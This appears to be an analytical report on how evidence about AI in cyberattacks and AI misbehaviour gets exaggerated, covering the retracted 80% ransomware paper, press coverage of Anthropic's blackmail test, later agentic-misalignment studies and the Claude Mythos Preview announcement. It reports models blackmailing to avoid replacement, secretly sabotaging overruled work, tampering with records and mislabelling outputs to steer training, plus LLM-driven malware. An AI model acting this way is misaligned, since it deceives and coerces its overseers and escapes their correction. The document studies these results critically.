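In *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?*, Hughes, Collier and Thomas (2026) used a collection of more than 100 million posts from underground forums and chat channels. Up to the end of 2025, they found plenty of interest in AI but little disruption. Criminals used it mostly in areas they had already automated, such as social media bots and search engine fraud. People who were already skilled used it for routine programming, while beginners got more from ready-made scripts than from AI. Hughes and colleagues warn that security companies have "clear incentives to present small-scale experimental adoption as a major phenomenon", although they did not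 measure how often companies do this.

Their finding covers only the criminal underground, not government hackers or serious organised crime. It also predates the 2026 models that completed AISI's simulated attacks, so it is weak evidence about what criminals are doing now.

Security companies sometimes play down the threat themselves. Unit 42 is the research team of Palo Alto Networks, which sells firewalls and security software. For *The State of AI-Enabled Malware August 2026* (2026), it collected 405 malware samples with some connection to AI and found only 12 of them on customers' machines. Most of the rest were demonstrations by researchers, samples that companies had used to test their own defences, or ordinary malware with a name like "ChatGPT" attached. Counting the samples in public collections would have greatly overestimated the number in use.

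Of the 12 samples, seven were versions of the same ransomware, and Unit 42 included another only because criminals had distributed it alongside fake AI branding. The number of samples also doesn't measure the number of attacks, since one of them, a fake recipe app, turned up at more than 50 organisations.

The finding became broader as people repeated it. In the body of the report, Unit 42 writes that it found no evidence that the other 97% had reached a customer's machine or passed through a customer's firewall. Its summary states that such samples "have never reached a production environment", which would also cover the computers of non-customers. SecurityWeek, a trade publication, then reported in *AI Speeds Up Malware Development, Not Its Success Rate* that the samples had never reached "a real target".

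The title is also misleading about the date, because Unit 42's records from customers' machines and networks ended in June 2025, 14 months before it published the report.

Unit 42 concludes that existing defences catch AI-enabled malware and names the Palo Alto Networks products that did so, a reassuring result that also suits the company. The conclusion may well be true of the samples it studied, but someone had already found those samples and linked them to AI, so they provide little evidence about malware that nobody has recognised as AI-written.

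Sophos (2026), another security vendor, points out that investigators often can't see whether an attacker had help from AI. In one case they could tell only because the attacker had left development files on a machine Sophos could examine. Sophos concludes that AI-assisted attacks are probably more common than any vendor can prove. This is plausible, but it is also convenient for a vendor, because it means that a low number of confirmed cases need not be taken as a sign that the threat is small.

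The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) similarly concludes that evidence of attackers' use of AI comes mainly from incident and threat reports, which rarely support a confident claim that AI caused a trend.

*A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) describes an attempt to estimate how exposed large financial firms are to AI-enabled attacks. The researchers assumed that almost all sophisticated attacks on the sector now involve AI in some way, based partly on assessments by IBM's security team and a financial industry group. But they declined to give an estimate because they found no source that categorized breaches by how much AI had contributed.

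## The claim that 80 percent of ransomware attacks use AI

*Rethinking the Cybersecurity Arms Race* (Siegel, Zeijlemaker and colleagues, 2025) claimed that AI drove 80% of ransomware attacks, in which criminals typically lock a victim's files and demand payment. It was released in April 2025 as a working paper and had not gone through a journal's review. Michael Siegel and Sander Zeijlemaker belonged to Cybersecurity at MIT Sloan, a research programme at MIT's business school. Their two co-authors worked for Safe Security, which sells software that estimates a company's cyber risk.

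News sites and security companies repeated the 80 percent figure that autumn, and MIT took the paper offline at the end of October. The paper's tables show that the study did not measure how many attacks used AI.

### What the researchers counted

Siegel and colleagues state the claim most exactly in the body of the paper, where they write that 80.83% of recorded ransomware events in 2024 "were attributed to threat actors utilizing AI". A threat actor is a person or group that carries out attacks. The percentage represents 2,272 events out of 2,811.

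The paper counted 2,272 attacks by adding up every recorded attack in 2024 by eight ransomware gangs that it said used AI. These ranged from LockBit, with 815 attacks, to FunkSec, with 74. The total included all of the gangs' attacks, whether or not anyone had found signs of AI in them.

In a hypothetical case, one gang carries out 500 attacks and uses a chatbot in one of them, to translate a ransom note. A second gang carries out 125 attacks and never uses AI. The method counts all 500 of the first gang's attacks as using AI, which gives 500 out of 625, or 80%, although AI played a part in only one attack, or 0.16%. The method can also undercount, since it counts none of the attacks by a gang that isn't on the list as using AI, even if that gang uses AI every day.

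The total of 2,811 is also strange. It exactly matches the number of attacks that a later table gives for just ten gangs in 2024, although Siegel and colleagues call it the total number of recorded ransomware events and in one place say it covers 2023 and 2024. The table's heading describes all ten gangs as associated with AI, yet the supposedly AI-free 20% consists of the attacks by two of them, Play and Medusa. Attacks by all other gangs are missing, including those by Clop, which the paper elsewhere presents as a strong example of AI-powered ransomware.

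The later table also has figures for 2023, so it is possible to repeat the calculation for that year:

| Recorded attacks | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Eight gangs counted as using AI | 2,262 | 2,272 |
| Play and Medusa | 489 | 539 |
| All ten gangs | 2,751 | 2,811 |
| Share counted as using AI | 82.2% | 80.8% |

Siegel and colleagues describe a "surge" in AI-driven attacks, but by their own method AI's share fell slightly. The method could hardly have detected a real rise, because it classifies each gang as either using AI or not using it for the whole period.

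It is also unclear how a gang qualified as "AI-enabled". Siegel and colleagues never define the term, but they cite a source for each of the eight gangs. For four of them, including LockBit and RansomHub, the source is an advisory from CISA, the American government's cybersecurity agency. *Security Community Slams MIT-linked Report Claiming AI Powers 80% of Ransomware* (Gooding, 2025) reports that none of the CISA advisories the paper cites mention AI. Those four gangs account for 1,707 of the 2,272 attacks.

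The reference for a fifth gang, Akira, is a web page whose title describes the gang as "poised" to launch AI-driven attacks in 2025, which was after the counted attacks took place. FunkSec has the most relevant reference, a report by the security company Check Point with "AI-powered ransomware" in its title. If all 74 of FunkSec's attacks used AI, they would make up 2.6% of the total.

### From gangs that use AI to attacks that use AI

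The claim changed before any journalist saw it. The paper's title includes the phrase "When 80% of Ransomware Attacks are AI-Driven", and its summary states that "AI drives 80% of the ransomware attacks". Both describe attacks, whereas the original claim was about gangs. Both also replace "utilizing" with a form of "drive", which suggests that AI carried out most of the tasks in an attack.

MIT Sloan then promoted the paper in an article on its website. The article was originally titled "80 percent of ransomware attacks now use artificial intelligence", according to Briefly's *MIT Sloan shelves paper about AI-driven ransomware*, which reproduces part of a report by the news site The Register. *MIT researchers found 80% of ransomware attacks now use artificial intelligence*, a post on the personal blog Notaspampeanas, appears to preserve some of the article's text, including the claim that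 AI "powered" 80% of the 2,800 attacks.

The press mostly repeated the claim, with small additions. In *MIT Sloan*, an article for the technology site Dataconomy, Çelebi (2025) wrote that 80% of attacks "now rely on AI". TechRadar's *Only 20% of ransomware is not powered by AI* treated the two gangs that the researchers had left out of the count as if they had been found not to use AI. Security Boulevard's *Artificial Intelligence Used in 80% of Ransomware Attacks* (2025) reported that attackers used AI "80.8% of the time". In *When Ransomware Meets AI*, on the trade site SecureWorld, Sivesind (2025) assured readers that the statistic "isn't theoretical".

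Some writers also extended the percentage to a broader group of attacks. Mugglehead's *Eight out of 10 latest ransomware attacks are AI-powered, MIT says* applied it to "the world's latest ransomware attacks". *The AI Paradox* (2025), a blog post by the cloud computing company Expedient, applied it to "current" attacks. The post is dated November 6, about a week after MIT removed the paper.

None of these writers needed to exaggerate much, because the biggest change was already in the paper's summary and MIT's article. A reporter who checked the headline against the summary would have found that they matched. The reporter would have had to read the body of the paper and add up the figures in a table to see the problem.

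MIT's name probably helped too. Security Boulevard, Mugglehead and Expedient all introduced the number as MIT's finding, which sounds more independent than a finding by MIT and a company that sells cyber risk software.

### The criticism

Security researchers noticed the paper in late October 2025. TechRadar's *Well, that is awkward* reports that Kevin Beaumont called it "absolutely ridiculous" and "almost complete nonsense". Beaumont, who monitors many of the gangs, said that the paper gave no evidence for describing almost every major gang as using AI, and that the description was false. Marcus Hutchins, another security researcher, wrote that the paper basically counted a gang as using AI if it was known to use it "for anything in any capacity", and never explained how the authors knew even that. Hutchins had tracked many of the gangs professionally and said that they did not use AI.

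Much of the ridicule concerned old malware. Siegel and colleagues describe WannaCry and NotPetya, two worms that spread in 2017, as examples of "AI-powered self-propagating attacks". They also write that the REvil gang used AI to set its ransom demands. Beaumont replied that REvil did no such thing, that CISA had never said so, and that the gang was operating before the boom in generative AI. Siegel and colleagues also attribute "AI-like features" to Emotet, a program that helped install ransomware. Beaumont pointed out that Emotet had not existed for many years.

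Removing these examples would not change the 80.83%, because none of them is among the eight gangs in the count. But they show that Siegel and colleagues often present ordinary criminal habits as signs of AI. These habits include choosing valuable files, deleting backups and attacking at weekends, all of which people can do themselves or with simple scripts.

The critics also simplified the paper's claim. Pixel Envy's *MIT Sloan Quietly Shelves A.I. Ransomware Study* quotes Beaumont as saying that the paper had linked 80% of incidents to generative AI, the kind behind chatbots. The paper's claim was about AI in general, which includes older kinds of machine learning. TechRadar and Techzine both added that Google's AI search summary had rejected the 80% figure, but this is weak evidence, and the criticism was well supported without it.

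### Ties between the authors and the vendor

The paper's title page shows that two authors worked for Safe Security, but the paper contains no statement about funding or conflicts of interest. Other ties were harder to see. Safe Security's undated web page *Technical Advisory Board* lists Siegel as a member. Safe Security's *Business operations and technology leader Suja Chandrasekaran joins SAFE’s Board of Advisors* advertises algorithms "co-developed with MIT". The programme for Cybersecurity at MIT Sloan's *AI & Cybersecurity Conference 2025* (2025), held the month after the paper's release, lists Siegel as the moderator of a panel that included Vidit Baxi, a Safe Security co-founder and one of the paper's authors.

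Siegel and colleagues also recommend using AI to measure cyber risk, and Safe Security sells that kind of product. For this recommendation, they cite an article on Safe Security's own website about how the company is transforming the field.

Some reports made claims that the public documents don't confirm. Techzine wrote that two MIT professors sat on Safe Security's board and that the company was funding the collaboration. Safe Security's page shows one person with an MIT title, Siegel, and his seat is on a technical advisory board, not the board of directors. Gooding reports that companies pay to take part in the MIT programme, but neither MIT nor Safe Security appears to have published confirmation that Safe Security paid.

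Studies of drug trials give good reason to look harder at a paper with ties like these, but a reader could find this paper's main faults in its tables without knowing about the ties.

### What MIT did

By October 31, MIT had taken the paper down and left a note saying it was "being updated based on some recent reviews". Siegel told reporters that the team was working as fast as possible on a new version. He said the main points were that AI use in ransomware was increasing, that "we should find a way to measure it", and that companies could prepare. These points are much more modest than a percentage with two decimal places, but they still include the claim of an increase, which the paper's table does not support.

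MIT Sloan also changed its article, Church's *AI cyberattacks and three pillars for defense*, which now says that attackers use AI "regularly" and gives no percentage. An editor's note says that references to a working paper were removed, but it doesn't identify the paper or mention that the headline changed. Someone who had already quoted the 80% figure could read the new version without learning that anything was wrong with the figure.

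TechRadar and Techzine called this a withdrawal and a retraction. In its public notes, MIT said only that the paper was being updated, not that the number was wrong. Pixel Envy noticed that the same journalist had written both of TechRadar's stories, the one repeating the claim and the one about its collapse. In the second story, the journalist wrote that "several outlets" had cited the paper but did not mention that TechRadar was one of them. The first story had no update or link to the second.

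No revised version seems to have appeared in public. At the start of December 2026, Cybersecurity at MIT Sloan's *CAMS Research Framework*, a page that includes the programme's publications, did not list one, although some of the programme's papers are available only to members. The programme's newsletter for the last three months of 2025, *Newsletter #61* (2025), did not mention the affair.

### Other evidence from 2025

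Reports based on real incidents were much less dramatic. Gooding compares the paper with the 2025 threat report from ENISA, the European Union's cybersecurity agency. ENISA found criminals using AI to write scam emails, imitate voices and sort through data for promising victims. The only malware it knew of that used AI while running was made for demonstration. Verizon's 2025 report on data breaches found ransomware in 44% of confirmed breaches, and listed stolen passwords and unpatched software flaws as the main ways attackers got in.

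Neither report directly tests the 80 percent figure, because neither counted the ransomware attacks that involved AI. Investigators often cannot tell whether attackers used AI, so some use will have gone unrecorded. But if AI had driven four out of five attacks, the reports would probably contain more evidence of it.

At the other extreme, Beaumont wrote that generative AI ransomware "is not a thing". That may have been slightly too strong even then, because most of the AI-linked samples Unit 42 found on its customers' machines were ransomware.

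The best-known example of AI ransomware that year came from a university. The security company ESET announced that it had found the first AI-powered ransomware, which it named PromptLock. Slashdot's *First AI-Powered 'Self-Composing' Ransomware Was Actually Just a University Research Project* reports that academic security researchers had built it as a prototype. The program contained written instructions for a language model, which produced the malicious code while the program ran. The technique worked well enough to publish, so PromptLock was a fair warning about what criminals might do, but it would be wrong to present this test as something criminals had already done.

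### Ransomware and AI in 2026

The critics were describing attacks up to 2025, and their remarks are a poor guide to 2026. AI models have since taken over simulated company networks without human help, though these tests had safeguards turned off and no active defenders.

Evidence about what criminals do is more limited. Anthropic analysed 832 accounts it had banned for breaking its rules on cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. It could see what each account had done with the model, which is much better evidence of AI use than a gang's name on a list. But the accounts cover many kinds of misuse besides ransomware, and they include only people Anthropic caught misusing its models. PromptLock ran a freely downloadable OpenAI model on a local machine, so no AI company would have had an account to ban.

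No public source appears to give a reliable figure for the share of ransomware attacks that used AI in 2026. To produce one, researchers would need to sort a sample of attacks into those that used AI, those that didn't and those where nobody could tell. The last group would probably be large.

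## News coverage of the Claude Opus 4 blackmail test

In May 2025, a few months before the PromptLock announcement, news outlets around the world reported that Claude Opus 4 had tried to blackmail an engineer who was about to replace it. Anthropic had invented the engineer, the company and the emails to test the model, and described the test in the system card for its Claude 4 models. Most of the outlets had no product that depended on the finding, but blackmail made a better news story than most other results in a system card.

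### The test

Anthropic asked the model to act as an assistant at a fictional company and gave it access to emails. The emails implied that the model would soon be taken offline and replaced by a new AI system, and that the engineer responsible for the replacement was having an affair. In the system prompt, which contains the standing instructions a model receives before it starts work, Anthropic told it to consider the long-term consequences of its actions for its goals.

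Claude Opus 4 often threatened to reveal the affair if the replacement went ahead. Even when the emails stated that the new system shared the model's values and was more capable, the model attempted blackmail in 84% of runs. The rate was higher when the emails implied that the new system had different values, but Anthropic did not give that figure. It also did not state in this passage how many runs the 84% was based on.

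Anthropic designed the scenario so that Claude Opus 4 could only blackmail the engineer or accept its replacement. When it had other options, the model strongly preferred to argue for its survival by ethical means, such as emailing pleas to decision-makers.

Elsewhere in the card, Anthropic called extreme actions like this "rare and difficult to elicit". The 84% figure is consistent with that description because blackmail was rare across everything Anthropic tried, and the figure comes from one situation that it had built to produce blackmail.

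Anthropic added that the model did not appear to tend towards this behaviour in ordinary use, and that it nearly always openly described its actions. It concluded that its concerns about the model did not amount to a major new risk. It also disclosed that, when given the opportunity, Claude Opus 4 chose blackmail more often than earlier models, which sometimes did so too.

### The follow-up study

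In June 2025 Anthropic and outside researchers published *Agentic Misalignment*, a study of similar scenarios. The title is their term for when an AI agent deliberately acts against the people it works for. Willison notes in a blog post with the same title that the researchers tested 16 models and emphasised that the problem was not unique to Claude.

Claude Opus 4 blackmailed a fictional executive in up to 96% of runs. The news report *Anthropic says most AI models, not just Claude, will resort to blackmail* gives rates of 80% for OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and 79% for R1, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. The researchers left two OpenAI models, o3 and o4-mini, out of the main results because they often misunderstood the scenario.

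Newstex's *AI models resort to blackmail when threatened* reports that Claude's blackmail rate fell to 86% when replacement was the only threat. When the researchers removed the threats, no model blackmailed anyone. This shows that the models were not simply using any compromising information they came across.

Willison also highlights a finding that blackmail was more common when the model stated that the situation was real. This is some evidence against the idea that it was only playing along with an obvious fiction, although a model's statements about its beliefs may be unreliable.

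### Headlines and opening sentences

Many readers see only the top of a news story, so we check what they could have learned from the headline and first two sentences of six articles. The articles are not a representative sample, and some explained the test properly further down.

The BBC's *AI system resorts to blackmail if told it will be removed* began by attributing the finding to "testing". But it described the targets as "engineers who say they will remove it", so readers could easily have thought the engineers were real people. Fortune (2025) was clearer, stating in a summary above its article that the model had turned to blackmail "in a fictional test".

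A month later, the news agency AFP distributed a story that spread widely. The version on the Pakistani site Geo, AFP's *AI is learning to lie, scheme, and threaten its creators* (2025), reports in its second sentence that Claude 4 "lashed back by blackmailing an engineer", as if this had happened in a real workplace. Fortune ran the same story, by Urbain (2025), under a headline that also included "during stress-testing scenarios". The technology site BGR then retold the story in *AI Has Started Lashing Out When Threatened By Humans*, which described the blackmail as "one of many incidents".

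The story returned to the news in May 2026, when Anthropic published an explanation of the behaviour. Siddell (2026) wrote in *AI threatened to blackmail human user after turning evil*, an article for the British broadcaster GB News, that Claude had "turned its ire on a user".

| Article | Said the situation was invented | Gave the rate with its condition | Said no such case was known in ordinary use |
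|---|---|---|---|
| BBC | Mentioned testing only | No, "sometimes" | No |
| Fortune, May 2025 | Yes | No, "often" | No |
| AFP, on Geo | No | No | No |
| Urbain, in Fortune | Mentioned testing only | No | No |
| BGR | No | No | No |
| Siddell, for GB News | Only in the third sentence | No, "repeatedly" | No |

It would be hard to fit all three points into two sentences, but the four words "in a fictional test" convey most of what they cover.

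Other headlines changed who the victim was. Ynetnews' *Claude Opus 4 AI tried to blackmail its creators* and Fox Business' *AI system resorts to blackmail when its developers try to replace it* both suggest that the model had threatened the people who built it. Anthropic's description mentions only an engineer responsible for the replacement, in a scenario set at a fictional company. Both articles were better than their headlines, since Ynetnews described the fictional company and Fox Business explained that the model could only make a threat or accept its replacement.

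Axios' *Anthropic's new AI model shows ability to deceive and blackmail* (2025) used a more defensible word, "ability", in its headline and mentioned further down that the emails were fictional.

PC Gamer did put the 84% in its headline, as a share of "rollouts". In machine learning a rollout is a single run of a test, but most people take the word to mean a product launch. The headline left out the condition, though the article said the number "requires context". The article also reported that Claude engaged in strategic deception more than any other frontier model. That finding came from Apollo Research, an outside evaluator that had tested an early version of the model. Anthropic thought the early version's excessive obedience to harmful instructions explained most of the result.

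Of these headlines, *Leading AI models show up to 96% blackmail rate* (Nolan, 2025) presented the number best. The full headline kept "up to", attributed the figure to an Anthropic study and specified that the models' goals or existence were under threat, but it didn't mention that the threats were simulated.

The test also entered a database of AI incidents and hazards run by the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries. OECD's *AI Models Defy Shutdown* (2025) has an AI-generated summary that begins by mentioning "research experiments", which makes clear that the entry describes research. But someone tallying entries without reading them could count an experiment as an incident.

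Most of the distortion came after Anthropic published its account of the test. That account mentioned the fictional company and the two remaining options within three paragraphs of the 84% figure, so although outlets often repeat the wording of press releases, this does not explain much of the distortion. By contrast, the 80 percent ransomware claim was already misleading in the paper's own summary.

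### Was the result forced?

David Sacks, co-chair of the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology, argued in 2026 that the researchers had manufactured the result. In Fox Business' *Expert rips ‘irresponsible’ AI study over blackmail scenarios*, he said that they "had to iterate on the prompt over 200 times" to get a "headline-grabbing result". He called the study "irresponsible" and said that in this setup "blackmail was really the only logical result". He added that a year later, nobody had seen such behaviour "in the wild".

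Fox Business gives no source for the 200 attempts. Sacks is right that the setup pushed the model hard towards blackmail, as Anthropic had acknowledged from the start. But "the only logical result" is too strong, because the model could also have accepted its replacement, and it did not attempt blackmail in 16% of runs of the version that produced the 84% figure.

In the same Fox Business article, Betsy Atkins, who chairs Google Cloud's advisory board, exaggerated in the other direction. She claimed that every model had "burrowed into systems they were not authorized to get access to", but in the system card's scenario, Anthropic gave the model access to the emails.

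The evidence that Anthropic wanted attention is stronger. Willison (2026) quotes a member of its alignment team telling the journalist Gideon Lewis-Kraus that the point of the test was "to have something to describe to policymakers", with results "visceral enough to land with people". This supports the suspicion that the researchers chose a dramatic scenario for its effect, but it doesn't show that they misreported what the model did. The stated aim was to persuade officials, which is a different motive from commercial gain.

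*Is AI really trying to escape human control and blackmail people?* also objects that the researchers designed the situation to elicit blackmail. Defenders of the test agree that they did, and think such a test should work this way. *Contrived evaluations are useful evaluations*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that needing "hundreds of iterations of prompts" does not make the research useless, because its purpose is to discover whether a behaviour exists and what brings it out. The post also suggests timing how long people need to elicit blackmail from different models. That would make the effort Sacks complained about a measure of safety, since a model that needs 200 attempts is presumably safer than one that needs two.

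This defence supports the claim that a model can behave this way, but not everything people have concluded from the test. A commentary in Lawfare, a legal and national security publication, treats the results as support for warnings that capable AI systems will "by default" use any strategy that might succeed, including criminal ones. However, Claude Opus 4 preferred ethical means when they were available.

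A later Anthropic study describes one partial example of blackmail outside testing. A volunteer who maintains a popular programming library rejected an AI agent's code change, and the agent published a personal attack to pressure the volunteer into reversing the decision. The agent coerced a real person, but it did not threaten to reveal a secret or try to avoid shutdown. Tests can also affect real people. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) describes unsanctioned actions by Mythos 5, though not blackmail, in nine of 43 runs.

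Fortune's AI newsletter weighed the value of disclosing such tests against the frightening headlines that follow. A company that expects those headlines has a reason to disclose less, which would leave the public worse informed than the headlines do.

### Lessons from the study of ape language

The most detailed criticism of this kind of research, *Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau et al., 2025) from AISI, compares studies of AI "scheming" with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach apes language. Scheming here means covertly and strategically pursuing goals that people do not want.

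Attempts to teach apes sign language produced wonderful stories. A chimpanzee called Washoe saw a swan and signed "water bird". But researchers collected the most impressive moments without checking how often such combinations would occur by chance. Funding for the field collapsed after the psychologist Herbert Terrace recorded every exchange with another chimpanzee, Nim, and found that the trainers had been unconsciously prompting the right signs.

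Summerfield and colleagues see a similar reliance on anecdotes in AI research. OpenAI's system card for GPT-4 reported that the model had tried to hire a worker through the website TaskRabbit and had falsely told the worker it was blind. People who repeat this story seldom mention that a researcher had suggested TaskRabbit and operated the website for the model.

Critics of the blackmail study object that its scenario blocked other ways of meeting the goal and put strong pressure on the model. They argue that the study therefore shows that models can do something harmful, but gives little evidence of how often they would do so in a less contrived situation. They also suspect that menacing cover stories make ordinary confusion look sinister. Nobody would be frightened if a model wavered after researchers told it to recommend one dessert and then told it that another was better.

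Summerfield and colleagues also object to the blackmail study's description of models as "willing to intentionally take potentially harmful actions". They compare a model to an actor, who can play a gangster convincingly without wanting to hurt anyone. The comparison is less reassuring for an AI agent that can send real emails, because it can still do harm while playing a blackmailer.

They also identify a bias unrelated to sales. Many of the researchers sincerely worry about AI and belong to a small community, so they may be too ready to see evidence of what they fear.

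Some of this criticism only partly applies to the blackmail study. The researchers ran the scenarios many times, so the result was more than an anecdote, and they included a version without threats. They could not establish how well the result would hold outside the fictional offices they tested. Summerfield and colleagues note that some papers in the field are more careful than others, and accept that their analogy breaks down because AI models, unlike chimpanzees, are improving quickly.

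No direct reply to the paper appears to have been published. Summerfield and colleagues answer some objections in advance, including the argument that the danger is so serious that researchers should accept weaker evidence. They respond that work that turns out not to be credible would damage the whole field.

### Later models

Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why* reports that by 2026 every Claude model since Haiku 4.5 had achieved a perfect score on the original test, meaning that none resorted to blackmail.

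*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) gives a longer account of the work. Anthropic now thinks the behaviour came mostly from the model's initial training on large amounts of text, and that later safety training, mainly on ordinary chats, failed to suppress it. In one experiment, showing a model examples of resisting similar temptations reduced its rate of misbehaviour only from 22% to 15%. Adding reasoning about ethics to the same examples reduced it to 3%.

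A perfect score on a well-known test is weaker evidence of good behavior than it seems. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a blackmail rate near zero after training on similar scenarios, but it misbehaved more often than later models in situations unlike its training. Anthropic also acknowledged that its audits could not rule out a model choosing to take catastrophic action.

The press distorted this better news too. *Anthropic finds answer*, an article on the German technology site Heise, said in its headline that Claude had "blackmailed software developers", then reported that "the problem is now considered solved". The headline is too alarming, and the second statement is too reassuring, since Anthropic described the alignment of highly intelligent models as an unsolved problem. The "sci-fi" in the GB News headline came from Anthropic's suggestion that the original cause was internet text portraying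 AI as evil and keen to preserve itself. If that is right, articles about an evil AI that blackmails engineers could contribute to the same behavior.

In *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026), one of whom works at AISI, tested 14 newer models from six developers in different scenarios. Their report adopts several practices that Summerfield and colleagues had asked for, including error bars and a warning that the scenarios came from a deliberate search for failures. Its opening summary also states that "these are not real-world incidents". But each case study still begins with the clearest example of bad behaviour the researchers could find.

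In one scenario, a model objected to an experiment at an AI company and its manager overruled it. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro secretly sabotaged the work in 11 of 20 runs. With so few runs, the underlying rate could plausibly be between about 34% and 74%. In a scenario about a company founder hiding a payment from investors, DeepSeek V4 tampered with the records in all 20 runs, and Claude Opus 4.8 did so in one. Lynch and colleagues warn against ranking models by these rates, partly because they had refined each scenario against only some of the models.

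Claude models did badly on another test, in which Lynch and colleagues asked them to label whether another model, which had refused a request on ethical grounds, had followed its instructions. They told the Claude models that the correct label would be used to train future models not to refuse. Claude Mythos Preview gave the wrong label in 85.6% of cases, compared with 16.7% when the consequences were reversed. A stricter definition of the labels cut the 85.6% to 6.7%, but the model then usually gave no valid label, mostly because it refused to choose.

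## The announcement of Claude Mythos Preview

On April 7, 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model it said was too dangerous for general release because of its hacking skills, and offered it to selected organisations. People argued about whether Anthropic had published enough evidence, whereas with the blackmail test it had published the important conditions and many reporters left them out.

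Anthropic claimed large improvements in both finding and exploiting software vulnerabilities, two abilities that people often confuse but that take different skills. A vulnerability is a flaw in software that an attacker could use, and an exploit is a working way to use it. A zero-day is a vulnerability that the software's makers don't know about, so no fix exists.

### What Anthropic claimed

Anthropic put most of its evidence in a technical post that accompanied the system card. In that post, *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities*, Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) wrote that the model could find and exploit zero-days in "every major operating system and every major web browser" when a user told it to.

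The researchers put a program and its source code in a sealed-off environment and asked the model, in about a paragraph, to find a vulnerability. The model could read the code, run the program and test its guesses. To avoid finding the same flaw hundreds of times, the researchers gave each copy of the model a different file, starting with those the model had rated most likely to contain something interesting. A final copy then judged whether each reported flaw was real and important.

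The oldest flaw they described had existed for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. It let an attacker crash a machine remotely. The model also wrote an exploit that gave a stranger complete control of FreeBSD computers running a file-sharing service. Anthropic engineers with no security training asked the model for exploits in the evening and had working ones by morning.

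The clearest comparison with an older model was about building exploits. Carlini and colleagues used flaws that Claude Opus 4.6 had found in the part of Firefox that runs programs on web pages. Opus 4.6 turned them into working exploits twice in several hundred attempts, and Mythos Preview did so 181 times. According to a footnote, the target imitated part of Firefox without its sandbox, the barrier that keeps a compromised web page away from the rest of the computer. The comparison is fair because both models had this advantage, but a success in this test did not show that the exploit could take over a Firefox user's computer.

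Carlini and colleagues anticipated that one of their cost figures could be quoted misleadingly. The run that found the OpenBSD flaw cost less than $50, but they warned that this number makes sense only in hindsight, because they could not have known which of about a thousand runs would succeed. Together, the runs cost almost $20,000.

Anthropic wrote that it had not trained Claude Mythos Preview specifically to hack, and that the model's hacking skills came from general improvements in coding and reasoning. This made its warning about those skills more urgent, because other developers were pursuing the same improvements. The explanation was also good advertising to companies that might want the model for ordinary programming.

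### What people had checked

Carlini and colleagues wrote that they had identified "thousands" more vulnerabilities of high or critical severity. Over 99% of the vulnerabilities they had found were still unpatched, so they withheld the details to avoid helping attackers.

Human experts had reviewed 198 reports. They agreed exactly with the model's severity rating in 89% of cases and were within one level in 98%. Carlini and colleagues wrote that if the rest were similar, there would be over a thousand more critical vulnerabilities and thousands more high-severity ones.

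The 198 reports supported that estimate less strongly than the percentages suggest. Anthropic sent the most severe findings to reviewers first, so the reports may not have been typical. It also paid the reviewers. Most importantly, it published how often they agreed about severity but not how often they rejected a report as wrong.

Anthropic published digital fingerprints of 15 documents describing flaws and exploits, so that outsiders could check some of its claims later. Nobody can work out a document from its fingerprint, but once Anthropic releases the document, anyone can confirm that it hasn't changed. Semgrep's *Mythos* cites these fingerprints to answer people who accused Anthropic of lying about its findings. The fingerprints are useful evidence about those 15 documents, but they reveal little about thousands of vulnerabilities. Carlini and colleagues also acknowledged that the files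 behind them "could be empty".

Anthropic made two separate claims in its technical post, that there were thousands of vulnerabilities overall and that the model could find at least some in every major operating system and web browser. Platformer's *Why Anthropic's new model has cybersecurity experts rattled* soon combined them, reporting that the model had found "thousands of high-severity vulnerabilities in every major operating system and web browser", which makes it sound as if each one had thousands.

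### Project Glasswing and the case for restricting access

*Are Mythos cyber capabilities overstated?*, an essay by a penetration tester (someone paid to break into clients' systems), quotes the system card, which says the decision not to release the model generally was "largely due to" its cyber skills. Anthropic instead gave access through Project Glasswing, a programme in which organisations would use the model to find and fix flaws before attackers had a similar model. TensorFeed lists 11 launch partners, including Microsoft, Google, Apple, Cisco, JPMorgan Chase, and the security companies CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks. More than forty other organisations joined.

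Anthropic committed $100 million in credits for using the model and $4 million in donations to open-source security groups. According to *AI agents vs code vulnerabilities*, a post on a site for programmers, participants who used up their credits would pay five times the price of Claude Opus 4.5. The credits therefore worked partly as a free trial for some of the world's largest software buyers. They could still help defenders, but they meant that the partners' praise was not independent. For instance, the security chief of Cisco, which sells security products, said in a statement released with the announcement that there was "no going back".

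Alex Stamos, a former head of security at Facebook, made the best case for the restriction. Stamos told Platformer that Glasswing was "a big deal, and really necessary", because models that anyone can download would catch up at finding bugs in about six months. Every ransomware gang would then be able to find flaws and turn them into weapons cheaply, without leaving records at an AI company. Stamos was chief product officer at Corridor, a cybersecurity firm, and so also had a commercial interest in the subject. (Platformer's columnist disclosed a conflict too, an engagement to an Anthropic employee, and gave it as one reason for asking outside experts.)

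Restricting access to Mythos helps only if unauthorised users are kept out and defenders fix the flaws in time. On April 22, according to Red Sky Alliance, Anthropic said it was investigating reports of unauthorised access. Fixing the flaws in time also proved harder than finding them.

The restriction was also brief. Anthropic wrote in its May 22 progress report, *Project Glasswing* (2026), that neither it nor anyone else had safeguards strong enough for a general release of such models. Less than three weeks later, it released Fable 5 to the public with safeguards. Masnick and Gellis (2026), of the blog Techdirt, report that Anthropic shut off access within days, after Amazon told the government about a way around the safeguards and the government imposed export controls. Anthropic may have been close to finishing the safeguards in May, but these events gave sceptics some reason to question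 how firm its original threshold for danger had been.

### The AI Security Institute's evaluation

AISI's evaluation was the main independent evidence in April. One part used capture-the-flag challenges, puzzles in which the model must break into a system and retrieve a hidden piece of text. Mythos Preview succeeded 73% of the time on expert-level challenges, which no model could complete before April 2025. These challenges test skills separately, so the figure doesn't measure how often the model could break into a company's systems.

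The second part was the simulated company network that Mythos Preview took over in 3 of 10 attempts. AISI estimated that the attack's 32 steps would take a human expert 20 hours. Mythos Preview completed 22 steps on average and Opus 4.6 completed 16, so the gap between them was smaller than "first to finish" suggests.

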